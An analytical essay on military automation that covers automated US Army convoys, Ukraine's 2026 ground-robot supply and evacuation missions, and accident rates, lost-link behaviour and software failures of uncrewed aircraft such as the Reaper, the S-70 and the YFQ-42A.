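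If each truck in a 16-truck convoy had a 1 percent chance of breaking down on a trip, about one convoy in seven would lose at least one truck. A driver can change a wheel, tighten a strap on a shifting load or smell hot brakes before they fail. Sensors can detect some of these faults but can't fix them, so an automated convoy needs mechanics in another vehicle or permission to abandon the truck.

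For these reasons, the number of seats emptied is only an upper limit on the number of people automation takes off the road. Some of the people who leave the supply trucks will return in gun trucks and recovery vehicles. They may be better protected there, but a casualty forecast that subtracts every driver and gunner will be too low.

### Sending fewer trucks

The 2009 study looked at how many casualties the Army could avoid by using less fuel and water, not by using robots. It estimated that there would be 70 fewer casualties over five years if 20 brigade-sized units in Iraq cut their fuel use by a fifth. For a force of the same size, replacing the first 225 miles of the supply route with a temporary pipeline could avoid about nine casualties a year, though that figure doesn't account for the people needed to guard the pipeline.

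Cutting fuel use by a fifth removes a fifth of the fuel convoys, along with their drivers, gunners, escorts and mechanics. By RAND's figures, the minimally manned convoy puts 28 percent fewer soldiers at risk, but it leaves just as many trucks on the road. Doing both would reduce the number of soldiers at risk on fuel convoys by 42 percent, more than RAND expected from the partially unmanned convoy alone.

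Saving fuel with solar panels and better insulation is a surer way to reduce traffic to a settled base than automating the trucks, because it doesn't depend on software recognising obstacles such as a goat. But these measures don't reduce the need to deliver ammunition or fuel for tanks, so automation has more to offer an army on the move.

### From leader-follower to driverless base shuttles

The US Army showed the first ten of its leader-follower trucks at Fort Bliss, Texas, in April 2019, and planned to add 60 more, Axios reported. Griffin had predicted the year before that the Army would have self-driving vehicles in war zones before the public had self-driving cars.

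By 2024, driverless taxis were an ordinary sight in several American cities, but the Army had not equipped its truck fleet with the automated convoy system it had been testing. In 2020, after some 15 years of work, it had still not fully committed itself to automated convoys, according to *Automating Army Convoys*. RAND judged that year that the minimally manned version was ready for cities and highways, but that follower trucks with no one aboard were several years away even on highways. In a summary reprinted in *Automatización de columnas de vehículos militares*, RAND warned that it might be many years before fully unmanned vehicles could cope with rough terrain or enemy attacks. Soldiers went on testing the trucks in Louisiana and elsewhere, and in 2024 the Army turned to three companies for new self-driving kits for its heavy supply trucks.

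The Army now hopes to borrow from that industry. In May 2026, it and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, launched ROADS, a competition with up to $30 million in prizes. The goal is to replace some of the Defense Department's more than 150,000 "non-tactical" vehicles, the ordinary cars, vans and trucks that carry people and supplies around bases. Five companies or partnerships have reached the testing stage at Fort Benning in Georgia and Fort Hood in Texas (Nieberg, 2026, *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas*).

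The vehicles arrived at Fort Benning on 4 November. People are driving them manually for the first few weeks to map the roads. Development and safety tests will then run until the end of the year, and each vehicle will have a safety driver before it is allowed to run empty. The routes avoid the airfield, the ammunition stores and tactical compounds. Forterra, one of the competitors, plans to let soldiers order a ride through an app.

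These trials should save soldiers' time, which is one of the programme's stated aims, along with lowering transport costs. They can also measure how often the software needs help, which the halted-truck calculation depends on. But a mapped road on a guarded base in Georgia has few of the dangers that convoys faced on roads in Afghanistan, so good results there would mostly indicate how the trucks would perform on highways and in rear areas. Armies can learn more about front-line supply from the small robots that Ukrainian units already use under fire.

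The US Marine Corps also has a modest $20 million contract for autonomous vehicles, and Germany has a convoy project called InterRoC, for "interoperable robotic convoy". Interoperability matters to NATO armies because they buy their trucks from different manufacturers and would have to share roads in a war. A German follower can use the breadcrumbs from a Dutch or American lead truck only if both vehicles use compatible radios, the same message format and the same encryption keys.

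## Supply by ground robot in Ukraine

Ukrainian units completed more than 200,000 supply and evacuation missions with ground robots in the first eleven months of 2026. No other army has tested uncrewed supply in war on a similar scale. The robots are low vehicles on tracks or wheels, far smaller than the trucks in the American convoy trials. Most carry a few hundred kilograms over the last few miles to the front, where a truck would probably not survive.

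### The last miles

Large trucks take supplies only as far as distribution points in the rear. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes how soldiers then move the loads onto pickups, then motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and finally their own backs. Each transfer makes the load smaller and gives Russian reconnaissance another pattern to notice.

The main danger is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers into its target using its camera. Farrell (2026) reports in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* that there are now so many FPV drones that ordinary vehicles can hardly make supply runs, rotate troops or collect the wounded near the front. The drones also force units to scatter into small, fortified positions, which need more batteries, jammers and building materials. Some soldiers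 have had to walk up to 25 kilometres to reach or leave their posts.

Ground robots carry supplies forward from the point where crewed vehicles have to stop. At some of the most forward positions, heavy aerial drones already bring nearly all the food, water and ammunition, but a ground robot can carry a heavier load and bring a wounded soldier back. It can also reach places that people have given up trying to supply. In Euromaidan Press' *Glovo on maxxed-out settings*, a platoon commander in the 42nd Brigade describes a position that had received nothing for ten days until a robot delivered 200 kilograms.

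In December 2026, a Russian FPV drone hit a Humvee that had gone to fetch an injured soldier. Robots from two units then brought out three wounded men, according to Defense Express' *Three Ukrainian Soldiers Rescued by Ground Robots*. Sending a crewed vehicle had probably increased the number of people who needed rescue.

### Counting missions

Ukraine's Defence Ministry recorded 7,511 logistics and evacuation missions by robot in January 2026. Its count for August was 25,136, revised from the 25,143 reported in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. The November count was a record 31,769, which brought the total for the year to 203,019, according to Ukrinform's *Наземні роботизовані комплекси цього року вже виконали понад 200 тисяч завдань* (2026).

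Units log their missions in Delta, the military's battlefield software, and specialists from Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster, check them. Units earn "e-points" for each successful mission and can spend them on equipment, which gives them a good reason to record every run. Some of the growth may therefore come from better record-keeping, but a fourfold increase is too large for that to be the main cause. The number of units using robots also rose, from 67 in November 2025 to 167 by March 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine builds its ground robots for the kill zone*. Purchases rose steeply over the same period.

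The count leaves out failed missions, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it. It also leaves out weights, distances and robot losses. The ministry describes the total as more than 200,000 occasions on which a robot replaced soldiers, but the amount of danger avoided varies from mission to mission. A robot carrying 250 kilograms might spare a dozen soldiers a long walk, or one driver a short trip. At the position that had gone ten days without supplies, the robot didn't replace any soldiers, because nobody was making the journey.

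Estimates of lives saved are weaker still. A soldier in a robot company of the Khartiia corps told Frontliner's *Robotic warfare* that the company's work saves about thirteen soldiers a week. That might be right, but there is no comparison group to show how many people would have died making the same runs.

### Tons delivered

The best-known figures come from the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion of ground robots. Bidochko reports that the amount its robots deliver each month rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later. About 95% of its robot tasks are logistics or evacuation, and the brigade reports that robots now evacuate all its wounded and dead from the battlefield.

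Three hundred tons a month is ten tons a day, or about one load for a large military truck. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* compares an earlier monthly total of 200 tons to 10,000 soldiers each carrying 20 kilograms on foot. At that rate, 300 tons would take 15,000 soldiers. The comparison overstates how many trips on foot the robots replace, because pickups and aerial drones would otherwise have carried some of the load.

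The 3rd Assault Brigade is also far from typical. In late 2025 the National Guard's Rubizh brigade moved 7,120 kilograms and 21 wounded soldiers by robot in a month, according to *Ground robotic complexes are a new factor on the battlefield* (2025). The 3rd Assault Brigade was moving about 40 times as much by January. The National Guard as a whole has reported nearly 6,200 tons, but this total includes deliveries by air, according to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія за допомогою дронів і НРК доставила 6,2 тисячі тонн вантажів* (2026).

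Andrii Kupriianov, a battalion commander in the 125th Brigade, estimated in a November 2026 interview with the Ukrainian outlet Hromadske that robots handled about 80 percent of frontline logistics for the Third Army Corps, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). Mykola Zinkevych, who commands a unit of armed robots in the corps, also said robots handled up to 80 percent of logistics and 90 percent of evacuations during an offensive that autumn.

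Neither man said whether he meant 80 percent of the weight or of the trips. "Frontline logistics" presumably means only the last stretch, since trucks still bring almost everything to the point where the robots start. The corps is one of the army's most enthusiastic users of robots, so its share is probably well above the national share.

### Seven robots for one soldier

A Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. His comrades lost six robots trying to fetch him before a seventh completed a 64-kilometre mission and brought him back alive. Bidochko, who cites an account by the Ukrainian military's news agency, argues that the operation was justified compared with sending rescue teams repeatedly over the same ground, although it looks disastrous if one counts only the machines.

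If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, the average number of robots lost before one gets through is

(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

A one-in-seven chance gives an average of six robots. At $5,500 each, the price soldiers near Kharkiv paid, six would cost $33,000. Few commanders would hesitate to pay even several times that to save a soldier's life.

With two-person crews, the same six failures could have killed or wounded twelve people. But no sensible commander would have sent a third crew after losing the first two, and perhaps not even a second after losing the first. The realistic alternative was to leave the man where he was. The robots let his commanders keep trying without risking a crew on each attempt. By contrast, when an American officer was stranded in Iran, commanders risked almost 100 people on the ground to get him out.

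But the casualty still has to ride through the danger that destroyed the earlier machines, and a hit on the return trip can kill them as well as destroy the robot. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, an FPV drone struck a Bizon robot during a 12-hour evacuation over about 12 kilometres each way. The operators briefly lost contact with the robot, but the wounded soldier survived. Armies publicise successful rescues like these, so the publicised cases are a poor guide to how often repeated attempts succeed.

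### Price, payload and lifespan

Soldiers in *Inside a Secret Workshop Near Kharkiv, Ukrainian Soldiers Build Robots* put the cost of a robot with its controls at about $5,500. The state seems to pay more on average. It had signed contracts worth about $250 million by May 2026, and by late July it had contracted for more than 22,000 robots. If the July total includes the robots covered by the earlier contracts, the average price was roughly $11,000 or more.

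Payloads range from 200 to 700 kilograms, according to DW, and the widely used Termit carries up to 300. Robots' lifespans vary much more. A company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal (2025) that his unit had lost two robots in its last 60 missions, one through operator error. A year later, a Khartiia commander said his robots on the Kupiansk front used to last 12 to 15 missions but now lasted three or four, which he blamed on FPV drones and mines (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*).

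The table shows what these lifespans do to the cost of delivery, assuming that each mission delivers 250 kilograms.

| Missions before loss | Source of the figure | Tons delivered | Robot cost per ton, at $5,500 each | Robot cost per ton, at $11,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 92nd Assault Brigade, 2025 | 7.5 | $700 | $1,500 |
| 13.5 | Khartiia, earlier | 3.4 | $1,600 | $3,300 |
| 3.5 | Khartiia near Kupiansk, 2026 | 0.9 | $6,300 | $12,600 |

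A truck does the same work much faster. A Termit would need about 33 trips to move one ten-ton load. The Lowy Institute cites a unit whose Termit spent 88.5 hours on 18 sorties in a month, or nearly five hours each. At that rate, 33 trips would take more than 160 hours.

If the truck costs $200,000, a figure assumed for easy arithmetic, it costs $20,000 for each ton it can carry, close to the cheaper robot's $22,000. Not counting fuel and wages, whichever survives more trips then delivers a ton more cheaply. On a safe road, that would easily be the truck. In the kill zone, the truck might be destroyed on its first trip and its driver killed. The financial case for the robot therefore depends on how dangerous the route is, but protecting the driver is a reason to use it even where it costs more.

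If robots across the whole front averaged 3.5 missions each, as they do near Kupiansk, November's 31,769 missions would have used up about 9,000 robots. The contracts signed by late July average a little over 3,000 robots a month. This comparison is rough, because units also build and buy their own robots and contracted robots may not have been delivered, but it suggests that most robots last longer than those near Kupiansk or that Ukraine is running down its stock. An officer in Khartiia told NV that robots remain in short supply, and his corps has been converting robots built for assaults into supply carriers.

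### Who drives the robots

Nearly all the evidence indicates that people drive the supply robots remotely. Kyiv Independent describes the machines as "not autonomous". The soldiers in the Kharkiv workshop steer theirs over the internet, so the operator can be far from the front as long as the connection holds. UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots* contrasts Ukraine's cheap, often remotely controlled machines with American programmes, which emphasise autonomy more. The ministry's mission count does not separate remote from autonomous driving, so the exact share of each is unknown.

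The 203,019 missions are therefore strong evidence that an army can move supplies without sending drivers along the route, but weak evidence about self-driving software. When a robot comes to a fresh crater, a remote operator looks at the video and chooses a way round it. A driverless truck in an American convoy would have to choose for itself or stop and wait for help, and the Ukrainian missions can't show how often its software would choose well.

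Remote driving also takes people. Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka of the Da Vinci Wolves battalion told the Kyiv Independent that each robot needs a crew and that "we haven't reduced personnel, we've reduced risk." A Khartiia robot company has to prepare the machines, plan the routes and run the missions. Evacuations may also need artillery fire and aerial drones to distract the enemy.

The Third Army Corps has the more ambitious aim of replacing about a third of its frontline personnel with robots by the end of 2026, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026), which cites Reuters. That could be compatible with Yabchanka's experience, since the corps could move soldiers out of the trenches to operate the robots. Fewer people would then be in danger, but the corps would not necessarily be smaller.

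### Jamming, mines and mud

Ground robots lose radio contact more easily than aircraft because their antennas are close to the ground, where hills, trees and buildings block the signal even without jamming. 24 Kanal's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026) suggests controlling robots through fibre-optic cable, which radio noise can't affect, or giving them some ability to continue alone. Cable suits short, known routes better, although it can snag or break. More autonomy would help on longer routes, but operators would again have to trust software to navigate broken ground.

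Mines and drones destroy many robots, and a commander near Kupiansk told DW that the Russians hunt them. His brigade sends its loads forward at night. Trenches, debris and soft ground can also stop a robot. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* includes a November 2026 photograph of soldiers on the road between Kramatorsk and Druzhkivka helping a robot that had driven onto sand.

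Each such rescue puts people back on the route the robot was supposed to keep them off. A unit can avoid this by abandoning the robot, which is easier to accept with a $5,500 machine than with a truck. The 42nd Brigade is building a robot to recover damaged or stuck ones.

A Ukrainian company that makes both ground robots and armoured vehicles says robots complement armour but can't replace it (Mukhina, 2026, *Robots won't replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both*). The company profits from selling either, but the need for armour seems real because Ukraine has an 80 percent shortage of armoured vehicles for medical evacuation.

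### Russia's robot losses

Russia also uses supply robots, and Ukrainian drones attack them. *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reports that the number hit each month fell from 460 in January to 215 in March, then rose to 511 in August. The ministry argues that each loss makes Russia use more manpower. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by late November the ministry had counted more than 4,000 robots hit that year and claimed the losses had made Russia return to using troops and armour for supply runs.

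The Ukrainian General Staff counts 3,213 Russian ground robots lost since 2022, a lower total than the ministry's for a much longer period. Part of the gap may come from definitions. The ministry counts robots "destroyed or knocked out", so a robot that is repaired and hit again may be counted twice. The General Staff also began listing ground robots separately in its loss tables only in May 2026, so it may have missed earlier losses or put them in another category. Neither explanation is certain, and both totals come from the Ukrainian side.

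The claim about Russian soldiers is plausible, because an army that runs out of robots still has to feed its men. But it comes from Ukraine, and confirming it would require a count of Russian supply runs with and without crews, which the robot tallies don't provide. If the claim is true, robots protect soldiers only while the supply of robots lasts. Ukraine would face the same problem if its own robots lasted only three or four missions everywhere.

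### The assault near Lyman

Armed robots have a much more limited record. In May 2026 Ukraine's 100th Brigade carried out a successful local attack with three of them. One distracted the defenders while another delivered 300 kilograms of explosives to their shelter. In early November, Russian Telegram channels reported a far larger attack near Lyman, in the Donetsk region, by 28 robots from Ukraine's Third Army Corps, with no infantry.

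According to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, 18 of the robots reportedly carried two anti-tank launchers each, two had automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosives to detonate in Russian positions. The Russian channels claimed their side had repelled the attack. 24 Kanal adds that FPV drones and air-dropped bombs reportedly stopped the robots. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, accepts that the Russian drones won but argues that the defeat matters little because Ukraine is building robots by the tens of thousands and the next 28 might get through.

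More assault robots might succeed, but numbers alone won't solve the problem the attack ran into. A supply robot can travel at night and succeeds if nobody notices it, but an assault robot has to approach an enemy who is watching, and the same drones that drove crewed vehicles off the roads can hit it on the way. Even if it arrives, a remotely driven gun can't search a dugout or take prisoners as infantry can. The attack did spare Ukrainian infantry, since none took part. Because operators controlled the robots remotely, the failed attack didn't test weapons that choose their own targets, just as the supply missions didn't test trucks that drive themselves.

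## Reliability: accidents, lost links and machine error

A Ukrainian unit that loses a $5,500 supply robot in a ditch can usually send another. A Collaborative Combat Aircraft costs about 5,000 times as much and may be carrying live missiles when something goes wrong. Critics say uncrewed aircraft crash too often for combat missions, and some accident statistics seem to support them.

An uncrewed vehicle can fail because a part breaks, because it loses contact with its operators, or because its software makes a bad decision. A person aboard could often do little about a broken part but could usually keep flying or driving without a radio link. Whether a person could correct a software error depends on the software and the time available.

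### When a part breaks

On 16 December 2024, a Reaper on its way to a mission over the Mediterranean suddenly slowed and began to fall because the joint between its engine and propeller had failed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Mishap* (2025) describes how the remote crew worked through checklists for 16 minutes, then shut down the engine and ditched the aircraft in the sea. The Air Force didn't recover the wreckage, so investigators couldn't establish why the joint failed. The manufacturer suspected a ring in the gearbox that had a history of wearing out.

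A pilot aboard could not have reconnected the propeller. He would have had to bail out or ditch in the sea at night, and rescuers would have had to search for him.

The Air Force lost another Reaper in August 2025, when a damaged wire shut down the fuel system during a 19-hour mission in the Middle East. White (2026) reports in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* that the crew, in South Dakota, tried twice to restart the engine. They guided the aircraft for nearly ten minutes without power before a forced landing buckled its landing gear. Investigators concluded that the crew could not have saved it once the fuel system shut down.

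The flight was the aircraft's first with a new engine. Air Force rules require a check flight after an engine change for most crewed aircraft, but not for Reapers. Investigators found no evidence that the engine change had damaged the wire, and a short check flight might not have exposed the fault. Still, if the Air Force takes more chances with an aircraft because nobody is in it, some of its crashes result from policy, and putting a pilot back in would not prevent them.

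Crewed aircraft crash for similar reasons. An F-16 of the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team, lost thrust over California in late 2025 because of misaligned fan blades. The pilot ejected and the jet was a total loss (Stassis, 2026, *'Misaligned' fan blades, loss of thrust caused Thunderbird F-16 crash*). Pilots also cause some crashes. In October 2025 a student pilot in a Skyraider II, a light attack plane, reached for the wrong fuel control and had to crash-land (Scanlon, 2026, *Pilot shut off fuel supply, leading to October 2025 Skyraider II crash*).

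Pilots on board have some advantages over remote crews when a part fails. They can smell smoke, feel a vibration that no sensor measures, or look out and see fuel streaming from a wing. A remote crew has only the instruments and cameras the designers installed, and the satellite link delays what they show.

### Accident rates

The US military classes an accident as a Class A mishap if it kills or permanently disables someone, destroys an aircraft or causes more than $2.5 million of damage. Losses to enemy fire don't count, so these figures leave out the Reapers that Iran and the Houthis shot down. The rates for individual aircraft types come from the Air Force Safety Center, and those for the whole crewed and uncrewed fleets come from Air Force Times (2022) and Air Force Times (2024). Years are fiscal years, which start in October.

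| Aircraft | Period | Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Predator | Whole service life | 6.45 |
| Global Hawk | To 2021 | 2.89 |
| Reaper | To 2021 | 2.32 |
| Reaper | 2017–21 | 1.39 |
| F-16 | 2019–23 | 1.31 |
| All uncrewed | 2021 | 1.96 |
| All crewed | 2021 | 0.94 |
| All uncrewed | 2023 | 2.91 |
| All crewed | 2023 | 1.18 |

The Predator crashed about five times as often per flight hour as the F-16 does now, but the Reaper's recent rate is only 6 percent above the F-16's. That difference is too small to be meaningful. The Reaper fleet flies roughly 300,000 hours a year, so its 2017–21 rate is based on about 20 mishaps, and chance could easily have made that number 15 or 25.

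Drones look much worse than crewed aircraft in the fleet-wide figures, as they did in the Congressional Budget Office's loss rates for surveillance aircraft. But the crewed fleet includes many transports and tankers, which have two or four engines and can usually land after losing one. The F-16 is a fairer comparison for the Reaper because both have a single engine.

Fleet rates also jump from year to year because the number of accidents is small. The uncrewed rate for 2023 is based on about nine mishaps. By 5 August 2025, with less than two months of that fiscal year left, the Safety Center had recorded only three. Outsiders can't tell how many of them involved Reapers, because the Air Force stopped updating its public figures for that aircraft after 2021. Accidents also fell across the whole service, which had fewer Class A mishaps in 2025 than in any other year of the past decade, according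 to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* (2026).

In 2023 uncrewed aircraft had a lower rate of the less serious Class B mishaps, which are mostly those that cause between $600,000 and $2.5 million of damage. They had 0.23 per 100,000 hours, compared with 1.95 for crewed aircraft. The combined rates for Class A and Class B mishaps were almost the same, at 3.14 for uncrewed aircraft and 3.13 for crewed ones.

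Crewed and uncrewed aircraft may get into serious trouble equally often, with crews bringing more of theirs home damaged instead of destroyed. If so, having a person aboard helps considerably. But the spare engines on large aircraft or the price of parts could produce the same pattern. A transport that sucks debris into one engine can land safely and still need a repair costing over $600,000. The uncrewed Class B rate is also based on only about one accident, so the pattern is weak evidence at most.

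The accident rates reflect lost aircraft and money more than harm to people. F-16 accidents killed 46 people, 39 of them pilots, from the aircraft's first flights to the end of fiscal 1990, according to *F-16 Flight Mishap History*, an Air Force table. A Reaper has no crew aboard to die in a crash, but it can still kill people on the ground. In September 2023 a spinning Reaper propeller struck and killed Stephanie Rodriguez-Cosme, a 32-year-old test engineer. Investigators found that she had received incorrect training on taking readings with the engine running.

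### The first 200,000 hours

New aircraft crash more often than mature ones because designers haven't yet found all the faults and crews are still learning. Air Force Times (2018) found in Safety Center data that mishap rates for the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk all started high and then fell sharply. Comparing a new drone's mishap rate with that of a fighter that has been flying for 40 years is therefore unfair.

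Heavy flying can explain a large number of crashes but not a high accident rate, which already takes the hours into account. Some defenders of drones miss this distinction. When an officer named Montgomery's Predators were having about 6.6 accidents per 100,000 hours, he told reporters it was "unfair" to call that rate high because the aircraft flew so much. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes him as saying that people notice the crashes and think, "Wow, they're falling out of the sky". His better argument was that the Predator was becoming safer faster than the F-16 had.

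By the end of 1982, the F-16 fleet had flown about 200,000 hours and suffered 31 Class A mishaps, or 15.5 per 100,000 hours, and five pilots had died. After about as many hours, the Reaper drone fleet had suffered 13, or 6.5 per 100,000 hours, less than half the F-16's rate. If the two aircraft had been equally safe, a gap that wide would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

Changes in the definition of a Class A mishap make comparisons across decades less exact. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the damage threshold was $1 million in 2009. It later rose to $2 million and then to today's $2.5 million, so some accidents that once counted as Class A no longer would. But the higher threshold can't explain much of the gap. Of the 31 F-16 mishaps, 26 destroyed the aircraft, and a destroyed aircraft counts whatever the threshold. Even if all 13 Reaper mishaps were total losses, the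 Air Force lost twice as many F-16s.

The way the two aircraft fly matters more. F-16 pilots practise dogfights, fly low and fast, and keep close formation. A Reaper spends most of its time circling slowly at a steady height, and never turns hard enough to make a pilot black out. *A Ten-Year Overview of USAF F-16 Mishap Attributes from 1980–89* describes how disorientation and blackouts in hard turns contributed heavily to the fighter's accidents.

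A Reaper also takes off and lands much less often per hour flown, and both are dangerous for any aircraft. General Atomics' drones average about 13 hours per flight, so 200,000 hours is roughly 15,000 flights. If an F-16 flight lasts an hour and a half, the F-16 makes about 133,000 flights in the same number of hours. On those figures, the Reaper had about one mishap per 1,150 flights and the F-16 about one per 4,300, which makes the Reaper's rate per flight nearly four times as high.

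Whether accidents are better measured per flight hour or per flight depends on the job. A commander who wants a road watched for a month needs many flight hours, and the Reaper did well on the hourly measure. For a strike on a single target, the risk per flight matters more. The Reaper also arrived about 30 years after the F-16, so its designers had better electronics and the lessons of the Predator to draw on, advantages unrelated to removing the crew.

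The Reaper's record shows that an air force can fly a large uncrewed aircraft for millions of hours and bring its accident rate down to that of a fighter. That record is a poor guide to the accident rate of collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), which will take off, turn and land more like an F-16.

### When the link is lost

Operators can't control an aircraft while its data link is down, so they have to give it instructions for a lost link beforehand. A ground robot can stop and wait for the link to return, but an aeroplane can't.

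If the aircraft receives no valid signal for a set period, its software usually treats the link as lost. The aircraft may climb, because hills and the curve of the Earth block fewer signals higher up, and then follow a stored route to a holding area. It circles there while the operators try to reconnect. If they can't, it flies to a base, where a crew beside the runway can take over by direct radio or an automatic system can land it. Operators may also choose an empty place for it to crash if it runs out of fuel.

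A stored route can go out of date during a 20-hour mission if a thunderstorm forms across it or an enemy missile battery moves within range. The crew has to keep revising the route while the link works, because an aircraft that loses contact will follow the last version it received.

If the enemy jams satellite navigation as well, the aircraft has to estimate its position from motion sensors, as a convoy truck does. With good sensors, the estimate drifts by about a nautical mile an hour, so after three hours the aircraft might be three nautical miles from its estimated position. That is accurate enough to find the right district but not a runway. The aircraft would need cameras, ground radar or a radio beacon to correct the error.

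Jammers have geometry on their side, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the antennas are equally good in both directions, the strength of the jamming compared with the operator's signal is

jamming ÷ signal = (*P*ⱼ ÷ *P*ₛ) × (*d*ₛ ÷ *d*ⱼ)²,

where *P*ⱼ and *P*ₛ are the power of the jammer and of the operator's transmitter, and *d*ⱼ and *d*ₛ are their distances from the aircraft. Suppose both transmitters have the same power, the operator is 100 kilometres away and the jammer is 10. The jamming then arrives 100 times stronger than the commands. At 5 kilometres it is 400 times stronger.

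To resist jamming, designers can fit antennas that ignore signals from most directions and radios that hop rapidly between frequencies. A satellite link also helps, because its antenna points up, away from jammers on the ground. But the enemy usually puts jammers near the aircraft's target, so the link is worst during the attack, when the operators most need it.

The risk of losing contact is the main military reason for putting autonomy aboard drones. If every drone turned back when it lost contact, an enemy could stop a raid just by jamming the radio links. Commanders can avoid that by using software that keeps the drone flying to a target an operator has already chosen, as Ukraine did in its 2025 raid on Russian airfields.

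### The S-70 over Kostyantynivka

On 5 October 2024, people near Kostyantynivka, in eastern Ukraine, saw one aircraft shoot down another about 20 kilometres from the front. The wreckage was from an S-70 Okhotnik, a Russian stealth drone weighing more than 20 tonnes. The BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* reports that Russia is thought to have built only four prototypes. A Russian fighter had apparently chased the drone and destroyed it to keep it out of Ukrainian hands.

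The fighter was probably a Su-57, Russia's most advanced, though Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, wrote that the video was not clear enough to confirm the type. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Russia Shot Down Its Own S-70 Drone Over Ukraine* put Russia's Su-57 fleet at only about 30. If it was a Su-57, commanders had sent a scarce jet and its pilot into range of Ukrainian air defences to deal with a drone. Shooting the drone down also didn't protect all of its secrets, because one outer wing landed largely intact.

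Neither government explained the incident when it happened. Analysts told the BBC that the operators had most likely lost control, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming. A former senior US Air Force official also thought so. RAND's *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (2024) treats the loss of control as fact. Another former official thought it possible but unlikely that Russia had staged the incident to mislead Western experts.

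Loss of control seems the best explanation, but jamming may not have caused it. A drone that loses its link should turn for home, and this one kept flying into Ukraine. Jamming or false signals may also have disrupted its navigation, or a fault aboard may have stopped it from obeying commands it was still receiving. A pilot could have responded to a jammed radio by turning round, but a failed flight computer might have forced him to eject over enemy territory.

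### When the software is wrong

Software can make a bad decision even when every part works and the link is perfect. Some of these errors are ordinary programming mistakes, and others come from how the software learns.

A program that learns from examples can fail in conditions that its examples left out. If engineers train it to recognise trucks from pictures taken in summer, it will still produce an answer when given a picture of a truck half covered in snow. It usually attaches a confidence score, but the score can be high when the answer is wrong, because the program learned to calculate it from the same summer pictures. Engineers can add snowy pictures to the training data, but they can't do the same for conditions they haven't anticipated.

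An enemy will look for those conditions. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, gives an example in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers working for DARPA spent several days training a system to detect people by having Marines walk around it. They then challenged eight Marines to reach it unnoticed. All eight succeeded, using methods that would not have fooled a human sentry. Two turned somersaults, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree.

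Decoys have also fooled pilots, who have bombed many dummy tanks. But a trick that fools one pilot may not fool the next, whereas one that fools an uncrewed aircraft should work on every aircraft running the same software until engineers change the code.

A software fault shared by a whole fleet changes the risk even if the average loss stays the same. Suppose 40 uncrewed aircraft fly on a given day and each has a 1 percent chance of crashing because of a software error. If the errors are independent, the fleet will lose an average of 0.4 aircraft a day and almost never more than three. If all 40 share a fault that appears only in conditions that arise on 1 percent of days, the average loss is still 0.4, but the fleet will lose no aircraft on 99 days out of 100 and all 40 on the other day.

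Identical software also has an advantage, because engineers can correct a fault once and send the correction to every aircraft. The Air Force has no equivalent way to stop student pilots from reaching for the wrong fuel control.

A person aboard can sometimes switch off faulty software. Safety pilots sat in the cockpit during the AI dogfighting trials for this reason. But they need to notice the error in time and have another way to fly the aircraft. In many modern jets, the pilot's stick only sends inputs to a computer, which moves the control surfaces. In 2008, moisture in the sensors of a B-2 bomber on Guam gave its flight computers false data during take-off. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed, and the two pilots could only eject.

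### The YFQ-42A crash

The clearest recent example of a software failure in an uncrewed combat jet is the crash of a YFQ-42A, one of the two American CCA prototypes, shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The Air Force stopped flying the type until 21 May while engineers corrected the software and the two organisations reviewed it.

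The company's president, David Alexander, gave more detail in an interview with Trimble (2026), *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. General Atomics' standard autopilot has flown 9.3 million hours on nearly 700,000 flights, but in aircraft that don't manoeuvre hard. The CCA needed a new autopilot that could make sharp turns without overstressing the airframe, and the new one had made only about 43 flights. Alexander said the company was moving quickly because the customer had told it to.

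The new autopilot uses a method called non-linear inversion. It contains a mathematical model of the aircraft and works backwards from the motion it wants to the control movement that should produce it. For raising or lowering the nose, a simplified version is

control movement = (*I* × *a* − *M*) ÷ *k*,

where *a* is the wanted rotational acceleration, *I* is the aircraft's resistance to rotation, *M* is the turning force already acting on it and *k* is the turning force from each degree of control movement. An error in the weight or the centre of gravity makes *I* and *M* wrong, so the autopilot moves the controls by the wrong amount.

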